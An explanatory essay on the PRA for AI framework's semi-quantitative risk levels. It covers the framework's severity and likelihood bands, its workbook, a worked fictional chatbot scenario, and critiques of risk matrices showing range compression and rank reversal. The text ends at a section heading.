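# Semi-quantitative risk levels for comparing AI systems, tracking versions and judging mitigations

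## What a semi-quantitative risk level is

A semi-quantitative risk level is a number on a short scale that represents the size of a risk. Assessors describe a way a system could cause harm, judge how likely and how bad that harm would be, put each judgement in one of a few numbered bands, and look up the level in a fixed table. Engineers and security agencies have used such scores for decades. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies the technique to general-purpose AI systems. Its framework, PRA for AI, comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and uses levels from 0 to 9.

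What a reader can conclude from two risk levels depends on what kind of number a level is and how the two assessments were made. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is at level 5 and that the previous one was at level 4. A reader would need to know both things before concluding that the new model is more dangerous, or that it is more dangerous by a quarter.

### Risk, and the numbers that describe it

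Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. They contrast it with ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. They prefer the safety definition for advanced AI because the aim is to protect people. Both likelihood and severity matter. For example, a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong every hour is almost certain to cause harm, but very little.

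Assessors can express such a combination in words, in numbers, or in something between the two. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, an information-security handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual definitions. A qualitative assessment uses categories such as "low" and "very high". These are easy to explain to a decision maker, but there are few of them, and experts will apply them differently unless each is clearly defined. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions both inside and outside the assessment. For example, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a presentation from NASA's Johnson Space Center (Boyer, 2018), gives a 1 in 300 chance that debris strikes a spacecraft in orbit and the crew is lost, which makes up 30 per cent of the total risk. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a total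 risk of roughly 1 in 90. Such numbers support cost-benefit analysis, but they take a great deal of expert time to produce and lose much of their rigour when they rest on hidden guesswork.

Semi-quantitative assessment falls between qualitative and quantitative assessment. It uses bins, scales or representative numbers, which translate easily into words, rank risks more finely than words do, and keep the role of expert judgement visible.

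How a reader may use the resulting number depends on its type of scale. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the operations used to create them, and three of his types are relevant here.

- On an ordinal scale only the order counts. Mineral hardness is the classic case: a higher number means a harder mineral, and nothing fixes how much harder.
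- On an interval scale the steps are equal but the zero is a convention. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Centigrade matches the step from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
- On a ratio scale there is a true zero as well, so "twice as much" makes sense. Weight is an example.

Stevens also tested a scale by asking how its numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. An ordinal scale still works after any change that preserves the order. For example, squaring every level from 0 to 9 gives a scale from 0 to 81 that ranks the risks in the same way. But the developer's move from 4 to 5 becomes a move from 16 to 25, so "a quarter more" becomes "more than half as much again", and neither phrase is meaningful. A risk level is ordinal at best unless someone shows that the steps are equal.

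The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply this typology ignore both the classical objections to it and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself thought that averages of ordinal scores go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he granted that researchers who averaged them anyway often got fruitful results. This dispute is mostly about which statistics an analyst may compute, and it does not establish how far level 5 lies above level 4.

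### Numbers that keep their meaning only at home

Under the NIST definition, semi-quantitative assessments use numbers "whose values and meanings are not maintained in other contexts", which seems to rule out comparison. The wording is older than the handbook. The US Department of Homeland Security used it in a lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010), with a note that the numerical results of one methodology cannot be compared with those of another.

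That note shows which contexts the definition means. A 5 on one company's scale can't be compared with a 5 on another's, but both agencies plainly expect people to compare a 4 and a 5 on the same scale. DHS illustrates the term "risk score" with a plant that installs a surveillance system and gets a different score at its next assessment. NIST allows relative comparisons between bins and even within a bin.

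The NIST handbook gives the example of a 0 to 100 scale with bins at 36–70 and 71–85. It describes the difference between scores of 70 and 71 as relatively insignificant and the difference between 36 and 70 as relatively significant. But a reader who sees only the bins will see 70 and 71 as different levels, and 36 and 70 as the same level. Readers of PRA for AI have this problem because it reports levels without finer scores inside them.

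Unlike a bare scale of 1 to 10, semi-quantitative risk levels are based on bands that refer to real quantities, such as odds, deaths and economic damage. "A chance of at least 1 in 10" means the same in any context. But a table then turns each pair of bands, one for likelihood and one for severity, into a single number, and different risks can get the same one. PRA for AI has fifty-four possible pairs and ten levels, so a likely, moderate harm and an unlikely, terrible one can share a level. Someone who hears "level 5" would do well to ask which pair it came from.

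### Which risk the number describes

Four terms describe what an assessor may have scored. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses. Marginal risk is the difference between that total and the risk under a chosen baseline, such as a world in which people have only the tools already on sale.

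Wisakanto and colleagues describe their levels as estimates of absolute risk, but they are less clear about whether that risk is inherent or residual. They present the framework as a way to assess how inherently risky a system is, yet they also have assessors record existing safeguards and consider evidence of how well those safeguards hold. A published level may therefore reflect inherent risk, residual risk or a mix of the two, and the developer has to specify which.

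A risk level also differs from a benchmark score, which records how well a system did on a set of test tasks. The score is a lower limit on ability, since a system that fails a test may pass with better prompting. It does not account for who will use the ability or what damage would follow, but it can still serve as evidence. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30 per cent of their attempts. The assessor treats this figure as partial evidence about whether a misuser would get round the safeguards, rather than converting it into a level. Getting round the safeguards is one step in a longer chain of events, so the assessor combines this evidence with estimates for the other steps.

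Capability thresholds also differ from risk levels. Several AI developers have policies that require extra safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, for example in helping with cyberattacks. Two models can cross the same threshold but pose very different risks if one is released only to fifty vetted customers and anyone can download the other.

### From missiles and reactors to AI

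Semi-quantitative risk levels derive from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method for identifying what can go wrong and assessing how likely it is and what the consequences would be. One of its main tools is the fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. According to Boyer, Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons.

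NASA tried PRA during the Apollo programme, when Wisakanto and colleagues write that the method gained prominence, but the estimated risk looked too high. A NASA procedures guide describes this episode as "legend". According to Boyer, the agency did not return to quantitative risk assessment until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime it relied on failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part can fail and what would follow.

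The nuclear industry took up the method instead. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts this history in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, which shares its name with a study published in 1975. The 1975 study took three years, cost $3 million and calculated the odds of a core meltdown, an accident that had never happened. A review committee praised its methodology but harshly criticized some of its calculations and its executive summary, which used "soothing tones" and ignored the uncertainty in those calculations. The Commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of meltdown. PRA regained favour, and by 2018 every commercial nuclear plant in the United States used it.

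DHS classes PRA as a quantitative method, and it can be quantitative for a reactor, because pumps and valves have failure rates. A neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates, and the worst harms have no track record. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore keep the chains of events but ask assessors for coarse bands, often a factor of ten or more wide, instead of exact probabilities. This guards against the false assurance for which the reactor study was criticized. However, levels alone don't allow Boyer's calculation of one risk as a share of the total.

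### The three uses and what they assume

Wisakanto and colleagues claim that standardised estimates of this kind allow systematic comparisons between different AI systems, between versions of one system over time, and between a system's risk before and after a mitigation (any measure that reduces the likelihood or severity of harm). They add that assessors must use the same methodology each time, and concede that levels for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible.

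They do not set the argument out step by step. Written as premises, it needs at least these:

1. The bands mean the same thing wherever assessors use them.
2. A higher level means a higher risk.
3. Different assessors of the same system reach the same level.
4. The assessments cover the same scope.

A likelihood means little without a period of time. An accident with a steady 2 per cent chance each year has about an 18 per cent chance over ten years, which puts it in the top likelihood band of PRA for AI, which begins at 1 in 10. Two teams using the same table of bands but different time frames would score the same danger differently. The framework therefore requires assessors to fix a time frame at the start and adjust any estimate that uses a different one.

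Anyone who has the table can check with arithmetic that a higher level means a higher risk. Agreement between assessors has to be shown with evidence. NIST calls this agreement reproducibility, meaning that different experts produce the same results from the same data. When Wisakanto and colleagues published, their workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, and they left studies of consistency to later work. In their procedure for teams, members make separate estimates and discuss large differences, and the team then adopts the highest estimate that remains. This rule is cautious, but it biases the result slightly upward, because a team of six has more chances to produce a high estimate than one person working alone.

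The headline figure in PRA for AI is the highest level that any scenario received, so it depends on the scope of the assessment. Adding scenarios can raise the figure but never lower it. If one developer examines twenty ways its model could do harm and a rival examines two hundred, the rival will tend to report a higher level because it was more thorough. The framework offers protocols of different depth and labels each assessment with a code that records the protocol, its version, and whether a team or a single assessor did the work. Readers can use the code to spot a mismatch in protocol, but not to tell how thoroughly the assessors looked for possible harms.

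Tracking versions also requires a stable rubric, the written table that defines the bands. NIST calls the underlying quality repeatability, the ability to repeat an assessment later in a way that is consistent with earlier ones, so that trends show. If someone redraws a severity band between two releases, a model can change level without any change in the risk it poses.

Judging a mitigation by a change in the risk level assumes that the mitigation caused the change. If the level falls from 5 to 4 after a developer installs a filter, the filter may be the cause, but so may an update to the model in the same month, or new test results that made the assessors less worried. Adversaries also react to safeguards, which DHS calls threat shifting and illustrates with drug dealers who move a few blocks when the police occupy their corner. In that case, the scenario that the assessors scored has become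 less likely, but another one, which perhaps nobody scored, has become more likely.

Some comparisons depend on these premises more than others. When one team scores the same model on the same day with and without a filter, any habitual leniency affects both scores and may largely cancel out. This cancellation can't be relied on when two rival companies each score their own model, even if they use the same workbook.

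## How likelihood and severity are turned into a level

PRA for AI comes with a spreadsheet workbook that assessors use to turn a description of an AI system into a set of risk levels. They record what they are assessing, choose one aspect of the system, write a scenario in which that aspect leads to harm, and score the scenario. After many rounds, the workbook compiles the levels into a report card.

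In this fictional example, a developer wants to release a chatbot to the public, and a team of assessors wants to know how dangerous it would be. All the numbers for this chatbot are invented.

### Recording what is under assessment

The team first decides how deep to go. Wisakanto and colleagues offer eleven protocols, which they call Assessment Maturity Levels (AMLs), each with a three-digit code. Apart from AML-008, a quick look at a limited range of topics, the digits follow a pattern:

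- The first digit gives the fineness of the analysis, from 0 for broad groups of aspects to 2 for individual aspects.
- The middle digit is 2 if the assessors also examine how pairs of aspects interact, which the framework calls second-order assessment. Otherwise it is 1.
- The last digit is 1 if they also use "propagation operators", a list of ways in which harm can spread through society. Otherwise it is 0.

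Wisakanto and colleagues recommend AML-120 for a standard assessment. If the chatbot's assessors choose it and work as a team, their results will have the type code AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T.

The team then fills in a form with the name, the date and the system's exact version, including whether it is a compressed copy of a larger model and when the assessors had access to it. The form also records the type of access, since a team that can only send prompts can't run tests that require the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. "Generational scope" can range from a single build to a whole product series, such as every model from Llama 2 to Llama 3. A level for a whole series can't show whether one release in it is more dangerous than the next.

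On the form, the team also records a time frame, such as one year or five, and its assumptions about the system's uses, tools and safeguards. For the chatbot, the team chooses one year and assumes that a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks and that the chatbot has no direct internet access. If the developer adds a web browser six months later, the team's levels will no longer describe the chatbot being sold.

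### From an aspect of the system to a scenario

An aspect is a characteristic of the system or its surroundings that assessors can examine on its own. The framework sorts aspects into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and settings through which the system can act
- impact domains, meaning the parts of life where people would feel the harm

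PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* presents this scheme as an alternative to ad hoc lists of risks. A team that works through it has to consider topics it might otherwise skip.

For each aspect, assessors hold everything else about the system fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. They consider both harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people do want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to produce the larger harms, but they also look for combinations of the two. For example, a system that is very good at planning but bad at following safety guidelines might competently carry out an unsafe plan.

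Suppose the team is assessing the chatbot's knowledge of cybersecurity and writes a scenario as a chain of causes. The chatbot's knowledge is enough to help someone find flaws in hospital software. An extortion group bypasses the filter and uses this help to attack a region's hospitals. Many of them run the same software, so one flaw disables them all. Emergency care fails, and about 1,000 patients die.

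Assessors can build such a chain forwards from a capability or backwards from a harm. They log their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

### The severity bands

Assessors next place the harm in one of six Harm Severity Levels. The full table covers seven kinds of harm, including damage to the environment and to relations between states. These are the parts with numbers, and one reference example for each band:

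| Band | Name | Deaths | Damage | Out of work for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1+ | $10 million+ | 300+ | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20+ | $200 million+ | 6,000+ | A plane crash |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700+ | $7 billion+ | 200,000+ | Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000+ | $40 billion+ | 12 million+ | The Iraq War |
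| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million+ | $35 trillion+ | 15,000+ | The Second World War |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million+ | $400 trillion+ | Most people can't earn enough to live | A third world war |

With about 1,000 deaths, the hospital attack belongs in HSL-3.

The death tolls come from a rule based on the Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on. Writing F(8) for the eighth number in the series, which is 21, the upper end of band n is

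HSL(n) = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7), rounded.

The upper end of HSL-1 is therefore 21, which rounds to 20. For HSL-2 it is 21 × 34 = 714, or about 700. Multiplying 714 by 55 gives 39,270 for HSL-3, multiplying that by 89 gives about 3.5 million for HSL-4, and multiplying again by 144 gives about 503 million for HSL-5. The next step would put the upper end of HSL-6 at about 117 billion deaths, far more than the number of people alive, so in practice HSL-6 has no upper end.

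Each band is proportionally wider than the one below it. The top of HSL-2 is 34 times its bottom, and the top of HSL-5 is 144 times its bottom. Wisakanto and colleagues say that this growth reflects how harms from AI can cascade through society, and that they chose the starting point to make the scales practical. They don't derive the bands from data on disasters, and other bands would be just as defensible. For example, five bands could also cover the range from 1 to 500 million deaths if the top of each were about 55 times its bottom. Compared with those equal bands, the Fibonacci rule separates small disasters more finely and large ones more coarsely, so an event that kills 4 million people and one that kills 400 million are both HSL-5.

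Wisakanto and colleagues converted the death tolls into the other kinds of harm. In most rows, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage and to 300 people out of work. The damage figure for HSL-6 is lower than this rate would give, probably on purpose. At the full rate, 500 million deaths would come to $5,000 trillion, which is more than all the wealth in the world. Two other figures look like mistakes.

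At $10 million per death, HSL-4 should begin at $400 billion of damage, but the table has $40 billion. The table's examples support the larger figure. Hurricane Katrina, which caused well over $100 billion of damage, is listed as an example of HSL-3, but the printed figure would make it HSL-4. Correcting the table would move any scenario with losses between $40 billion and $400 billion from HSL-4 to HSL-3, and would usually lower its risk level by one or two. Many plausible cyberattacks on infrastructure fall in this range.

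The job-loss threshold for HSL-5 has a larger error. At 300 job losses per death, it should be about a billion people, but the table lists 15,000, which is below the thresholds for HSL-3 and HSL-4. If an AI system put 20,000 people out of work for a year, the harm would therefore qualify as both HSL-2 and HSL-5. If that outcome were also likely enough for the top likelihood band, the risk level would be 5 under HSL-2 or 9 under HSL-5. A careful assessor would notice the conflict, but it would go undetected in software that applied the table mechanically. Anyone using the workbook should check its severity table for both figures.

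### The likelihood bands

The likelihood of a scenario is the chance that harm of the chosen severity occurs within the time frame. Assessors place it in one of nine Likelihood Levels. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate each level with two events. The table below shows one of them for each level, mostly events with easily calculated odds, and adds the odds.

| Band | Range | Event given as an example | Actual odds of the event |
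|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 or more | Rolling a six | 1 in 6 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A double six three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush on the first deal | about 1 in 72,000 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind on the first deal | about 1 in 4,200 |
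| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush on the first deal | about 1 in 650,000 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row | about 1 in 1.05 million |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A major lottery jackpot on one ticket | about 1 in 292 million for the US Powerball |
| LL-0 | Less than 1 in 1 trillion | A perpetual motion machine | none |

Four of the dice, coin and card examples are in the wrong band. Seven heads in a row belongs in LL-6, three double sixes in a row belongs in LL-4, and the straight flush and four of a kind are swapped. These errors matter because the examples are meant to help assessors judge small probabilities, which people find hard to tell apart. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists anchoring on predefined examples among the framework's weaknesses. An assessor who judges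 a severe harm to be about as likely as three double sixes in a row, and trusts the example, will pick LL-6 and get level 5 instead of the correct LL-4 and level 3.

The bands also have a gap. Wisakanto and colleagues describe them as successive orders of magnitude, but LL-1 ends at 1 in 100 million and LL-0 begins at 1 in a trillion. Probabilities in the 10,000-fold range between these two, such as the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot, have no band.

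The gap between LL-1 and LL-0 makes no difference for small harms, because both give level 0, but it makes a large difference for the worst harms. A 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophe that kills 500 million people gets level 6 if the assessor rounds it up to LL-1, but level 0 if they round it down to LL-0. Rounding up seems closer to what was intended, since the framework's examples of LL-0 are things that can't happen. The simplest fix would be to extend LL-1 down to 1 in a trillion.

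### Reading off the level

To estimate a likelihood, assessors break the scenario into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple formula with three factors: the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that harm occurs if someone misuses it. For the hospital attack it helps to split the last factor in two:

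- 0.8 that the chatbot is able to help find such a flaw
- 0.05 that an extortion group tries to use it in this way within the year, if it is able
- 0.3 that the filter fails to stop the group, if it tries
- 0.1 that about 1,000 people die, if the filter fails

The product is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 830. That is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the likelihood is LL-6. The workbook then uses this table:

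| | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hospital attack is rated LL-6 and HSL-3, which the table puts at risk level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues give a formula for the severity bands but none for the entries in this table. Bands this wide can give very different risks the same level (range compression), or even give the larger of two risks the lower level (rank reversal).

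The estimate of 0.0012 is close to the bottom of its band. If the team put the filter's chance of failing at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the product would be 0.0008, which falls in band LL-5 and gives a level of 4. The estimate would have to grow more than eightfold to move up a band.

Suppose the 0.3 came from tests in which single attempts got past the filter 30 per cent of the time. A real group can try again, and ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time. Replacing 0.3 with 0.97 raises the product to about 0.004, but the level is still 5. The level therefore changes if the filter's failure rate is cut by a third, but not if it more than triples. Publishing the product alongside the level would show readers how close the estimate was to a boundary.

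One scenario can have several outcomes. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance, if the filter fails, that the attack spreads to hospitals worldwide and kills 50,000 people. This outcome has a likelihood of 0.00012 (LL-5) and a severity of HSL-4, so it is also at level 5. Assessors have to pair each likelihood with the severity of the same outcome. For second-order scenarios, they are instructed to document the "highest estimated HSL and LL", which someone could take to mean the highest of each separately. For the hospital attack, that would combine LL-6 from the first outcome with HSL-4 from the second and give level 6, although neither outcome is at level 6.

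### From many scenarios to a report card

An assessment produces many scenarios, often several for each aspect. If a team does the assessment, its members discuss their estimates using a procedure adapted from the Delphi technique for consulting experts. They then keep the highest estimate that remains for each scenario. If three assessors end up at levels 4, 5 and 5 for the hospital attack, they record 5 in the log.

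The workbook then takes the highest level in each group of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer the maximum to an average because an average would dilute the most serious findings. For example, one scenario at level 7 and nine at level 1 average 1.6, which would make a dangerous system look harmless. Another advantage, which they don't mention, is that the maximum depends only on the order of the levels, so it is valid on an ordinal scale, where the use of averages is disputed.

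However, the maximum does not reflect the number of scenarios. Suppose that ten extortion groups, acting independently, each have a 5 per cent chance of attacking hospitals with the chatbot's help. If the team writes this up as ten scenarios, each is at level 5, and so is the maximum. If it writes a single scenario in which at least one group succeeds, the likelihood is about 0.012, the band is LL-7, and the level is 6, although the danger is the same. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider how often an opportunity for harm arises within the time frame, which favours the single scenario, but the maximum does not correct for a team that splits it up.

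The results appear in three documents. The report card repeats the information about the system and lists the highest level for each group of aspects. It has separate columns for the basic assessment, for interactions between aspects, and for versions of both that use propagation operators. It also gives the overall figure for the system.

The report card then sorts the scenarios by the part of society that they threaten, in a table and a radar chart. There are six default dimensions:

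- social fabric erosion, the breakdown of trust and connections between people
- economic system unraveling
- critical infrastructure failure
- governance breakdown
- environmental breakdown
- public health disintegration

The team would probably put the hospital attack under both critical infrastructure and public health. Whoever commissions the assessment can use other categories, such as those in a regulation. Wisakanto and colleagues introduced this sorting because they think a single figure for a whole system loses critical information. For example, one chatbot with a maximum of 6 might mostly threaten infrastructure, while another with the same maximum might mostly threaten public trust.

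The tallied risk matrix counts how many scenarios the assessors placed in each combination of likelihood and severity. If the team had split the extortion scenario into ten, the matrix would show ten entries at LL-6 and HSL-3, and an alert reader could see that the maximum understated the danger. But some entries may count the same danger more than once, because the categories of aspects overlap by design. The same attack might appear under both knowledge of cybersecurity and the ability to write code.

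The output log is a dated, fixed copy of every scenario with its reasoning. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* says that readers should always review the report card together with the matrix and the log. For the hospital attack, the report card would show only a 5, without the four probabilities in the log.

### The state of the workbook

The workbook is still in alpha. According to PRA for AI's release schedule, the developers released version 0.9.0-alpha on 21 October 2024 and the current version, 0.9.1-alpha, on 19 November 2024. They expected version 0.9.2-alpha in June 2025, but the schedule has no release date for it.

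The workbook also seems to lack some of the material described in the paper. Wisakanto and colleagues write that the workbook includes tables to help assessors judge how advanced a system's capabilities and knowledge are, but PRA for AI lists those tables among its upcoming updates, along with the finer levels of the taxonomy.

No completed assessment of a real AI system appears to be public. The framework's developers plan to add a detailed case study of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which Wisakanto co-authored, describes the framework but cites no assessment that used it. Experts in risk assessment have reviewed the method, and their comments on its workflow and the consistency of its estimates led to revisions.

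## What the order and spacing of the levels mean

In PRA for AI, a higher risk level usually means a larger risk, but the exceptions can be very large. Checking this requires a measure of risk that doesn't depend on the table. The simplest is expected deaths, which is the chance of an outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For the hospital attack, 0.0012 × 1,000 gives 1.2 expected deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this kind of measure, writing that users can derive expected losses from the framework's estimates and that policymakers could weigh those losses against the benefits of a system.

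### How much risk each level covers

Each cell of the table combines a range of probabilities with a range of death tolls, so it also covers a range of expected deaths. Level 4 appears in seven cells. The smallest risk among them is a 1 in 100 chance of one death, or 0.01 expected deaths. The largest is a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths, or 350 expected deaths. The same arithmetic gives a range for every level from 1 to 9, if 8 billion deaths is the top of HSL-6. A level's "typical" figure is the geometric mean of its cells' midpoints.

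| Level | Smallest expected deaths | Typical | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000007 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 350 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 5 | 700 | 500,000 |
| 7 | 70 | 16,000 | 5 million |
| 8 | 4,000 | 900,000 | 80 million |
| 9 | 350,000 | 80 million | 8 billion |

The typical figures rise steadily, but the ranges overlap heavily. Two scenarios at level 4 can differ by a factor of 35,000, which is an extreme case of range compression. The overlap also makes rank reversal possible. Consider these two scenarios:

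- A 1 in 11,000 chance of 3 million deaths is LL-4 and HSL-4, which gives level 4.
- A 1 in 90 chance of 25 deaths is LL-7 and HSL-2, which gives level 5.

The first scenario has the lower level but nearly a thousand times as many expected deaths, about 273 compared with about 0.28 for the second. This would happen even with a correctly printed table and a careful assessor, because the table ignores positions within a band. The first scenario is near the top of both its bands, and the second is near the bottom of both.

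### Why every risk matrix can reverse a ranking

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of risk matrices, shows that the geometry of the format causes both problems. On a graph with severity on the horizontal axis and likelihood on the vertical axis, a curve joining all the points with the same expected harm slopes downwards, because a less likely harm has to be worse to carry the same risk. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve has to cut through cells.

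Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that works through the proofs, shows that where two cells with different ratings meet, some risks in the lower-rated cell are larger than some in the higher-rated cell. The curve of equal risk through the midpoint of their shared edge runs into both cells, so some points in the lower-rated cell lie above the curve, where risks are larger, and some points in the higher-rated cell lie below it.

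This argument applies to any two neighbouring cells with different ratings. PRA for AI puts a 1 in 1,100 chance of 39,000 deaths, or about 35 expected deaths, at level 4. It puts a 1 in 900 chance of 800 deaths, or about 0.9 expected deaths, at level 5 because the likelihood is one band higher. Choosing different levels could make such reversals rarer or smaller, but only a table with the same level in every cell would have none.

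*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example that Cox built on a US military standard. One piece of equipment spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the ten-pound spill gets a worse rating for severity. Its overall risk is therefore "high" and that of the one-ounce spills is "medium", even though the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

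Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. PRA for AI does better because it has ten levels and covers a very wide range of risks. If scenarios fell evenly across the 48 cells above LL-0, the levels alone would determine the order of about 40 per cent of pairs.

Real scenarios are unlikely to fall evenly, though, because mild harms tend to be common and severe ones rare. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk that is low on both scales is rated "low", and a risk that is high on only one is rated "medium". A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.4 is then "low", with an expected harm of 0.16. A risk with likelihood 0.7 and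 severity 0.1, or the reverse, is "medium", with an expected harm of only 0.07. If all of a company's risks resembled these three, ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

### When a matrix agrees with expected harm

No risk matrix can rank every pair of risks correctly, so Cox asked what would make one roughly right. Eight to Late sets out the three conditions for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells.

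Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. By the argument about shared edges, a red cell then can't share an edge with a green cell, so the matrix needs at least one other colour to separate them.

Betweenness requires that a small rise in both likelihood and severity never takes a risk straight from green to red. A two-by-two matrix is too small to meet this condition.

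Consistent colouring requires equal risks to have the same colour. No matrix can achieve this everywhere, because the curves of equal risk cut through cells. Cox therefore requires it only for red and green cells, and allows inconsistencies in yellow ones.

Together these conditions leave a designer very little freedom. When both scales start at zero, the curve for a tiny risk runs through every cell in the left column and the bottom row, because even a certain event is a tiny risk if its severity is close to zero. So none of those cells can be red, and the other two conditions make them all green. The next column and the next row can't contain red either. A three-by-three matrix therefore has only one allowed colouring, with a single red cell in the top right corner.

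PRA for AI easily meets the first condition if level 0 counts as green and level 9 as red. The smallest risk at level 9 is 350,000 expected deaths, and the largest at level 0 is less than 0.01. It also meets the second condition, since no cell at level 0 is next to one at level 9. The rule holds for its bottom row, LL-0, where every cell is at level 0, but not for its left column, where the levels reach 4. The argument about tiny risks doesn't apply to that column, though, because the severity scale starts at one death instead of zero.

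It does fail the third condition. A scenario at LL-6 and HSL-6 is at level 8, but it has at least 500,000 expected deaths, more than the smallest risk at level 9.

These tests are weak for a table with ten levels, however, because they mainly compare the top category with the bottom one. That covers much of what a three-colour matrix is for, but a developer whose model has moved from level 4 to level 5 learns nothing from it.

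### Whether extra weight on catastrophes explains the reversals

One reply is that expected deaths are the wrong measure. Many people would consider one disaster that kills a million people worse than a million separate accidents that kill one person each. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that likelihood and outcome don't determine a risk until the decision maker has said how much they want to avoid each outcome. On this view, scores that don't come from the decision maker's preferences are meaningless. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, notes that organisations often build an aversion to high-consequence events into the decisions that follow from each level.

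Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that, for global catastrophes, the size of the harm and whether it is plausible matter more than a precise probability. In the HSL-6 column of their table, even a 1 in 100 million chance therefore gets level 6.

But extra weight on catastrophes can't explain why the scenario with 3 million deaths got a lower level than the one with 25 in the example above, because it would make the 3 million deaths count for even more. The scenario with 3 million deaths is about 122 times less likely, so the levels are justified only if 3 million deaths are less than about 122 times as bad as 25, even though there are 120,000 times as many.

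Wall describes a model in which people become less sensitive as losses mount. It raises the size of a loss to a power, which studies put between 0.5 and 0.8. Even at 0.5, 3 million deaths are about 346 times as bad as 25, so the scenario at level 4 is still the larger risk.

No other fixed weighting of the severity bands would explain the whole table either. An HSL-3 harm at LL-8 gets level 7 and an HSL-5 harm at LL-5 gets level 6, so the smaller harm, which is about a thousand times more likely, has the higher level. If both harms move down four likelihood bands, the HSL-3 harm gets level 3 and the HSL-5 harm gets level 4. The order reverses, although the smaller harm is still about a thousand times more likely. Multiplying each likelihood by a fixed severity weight would give the same order both times. Perhaps the designers didn't want even a remote chance of an extreme harm to look negligible.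 That would be a defensible policy, but it means that a level mixes an estimate of risk with a judgement about which risks deserve attention.

### Why arithmetic on levels goes wrong

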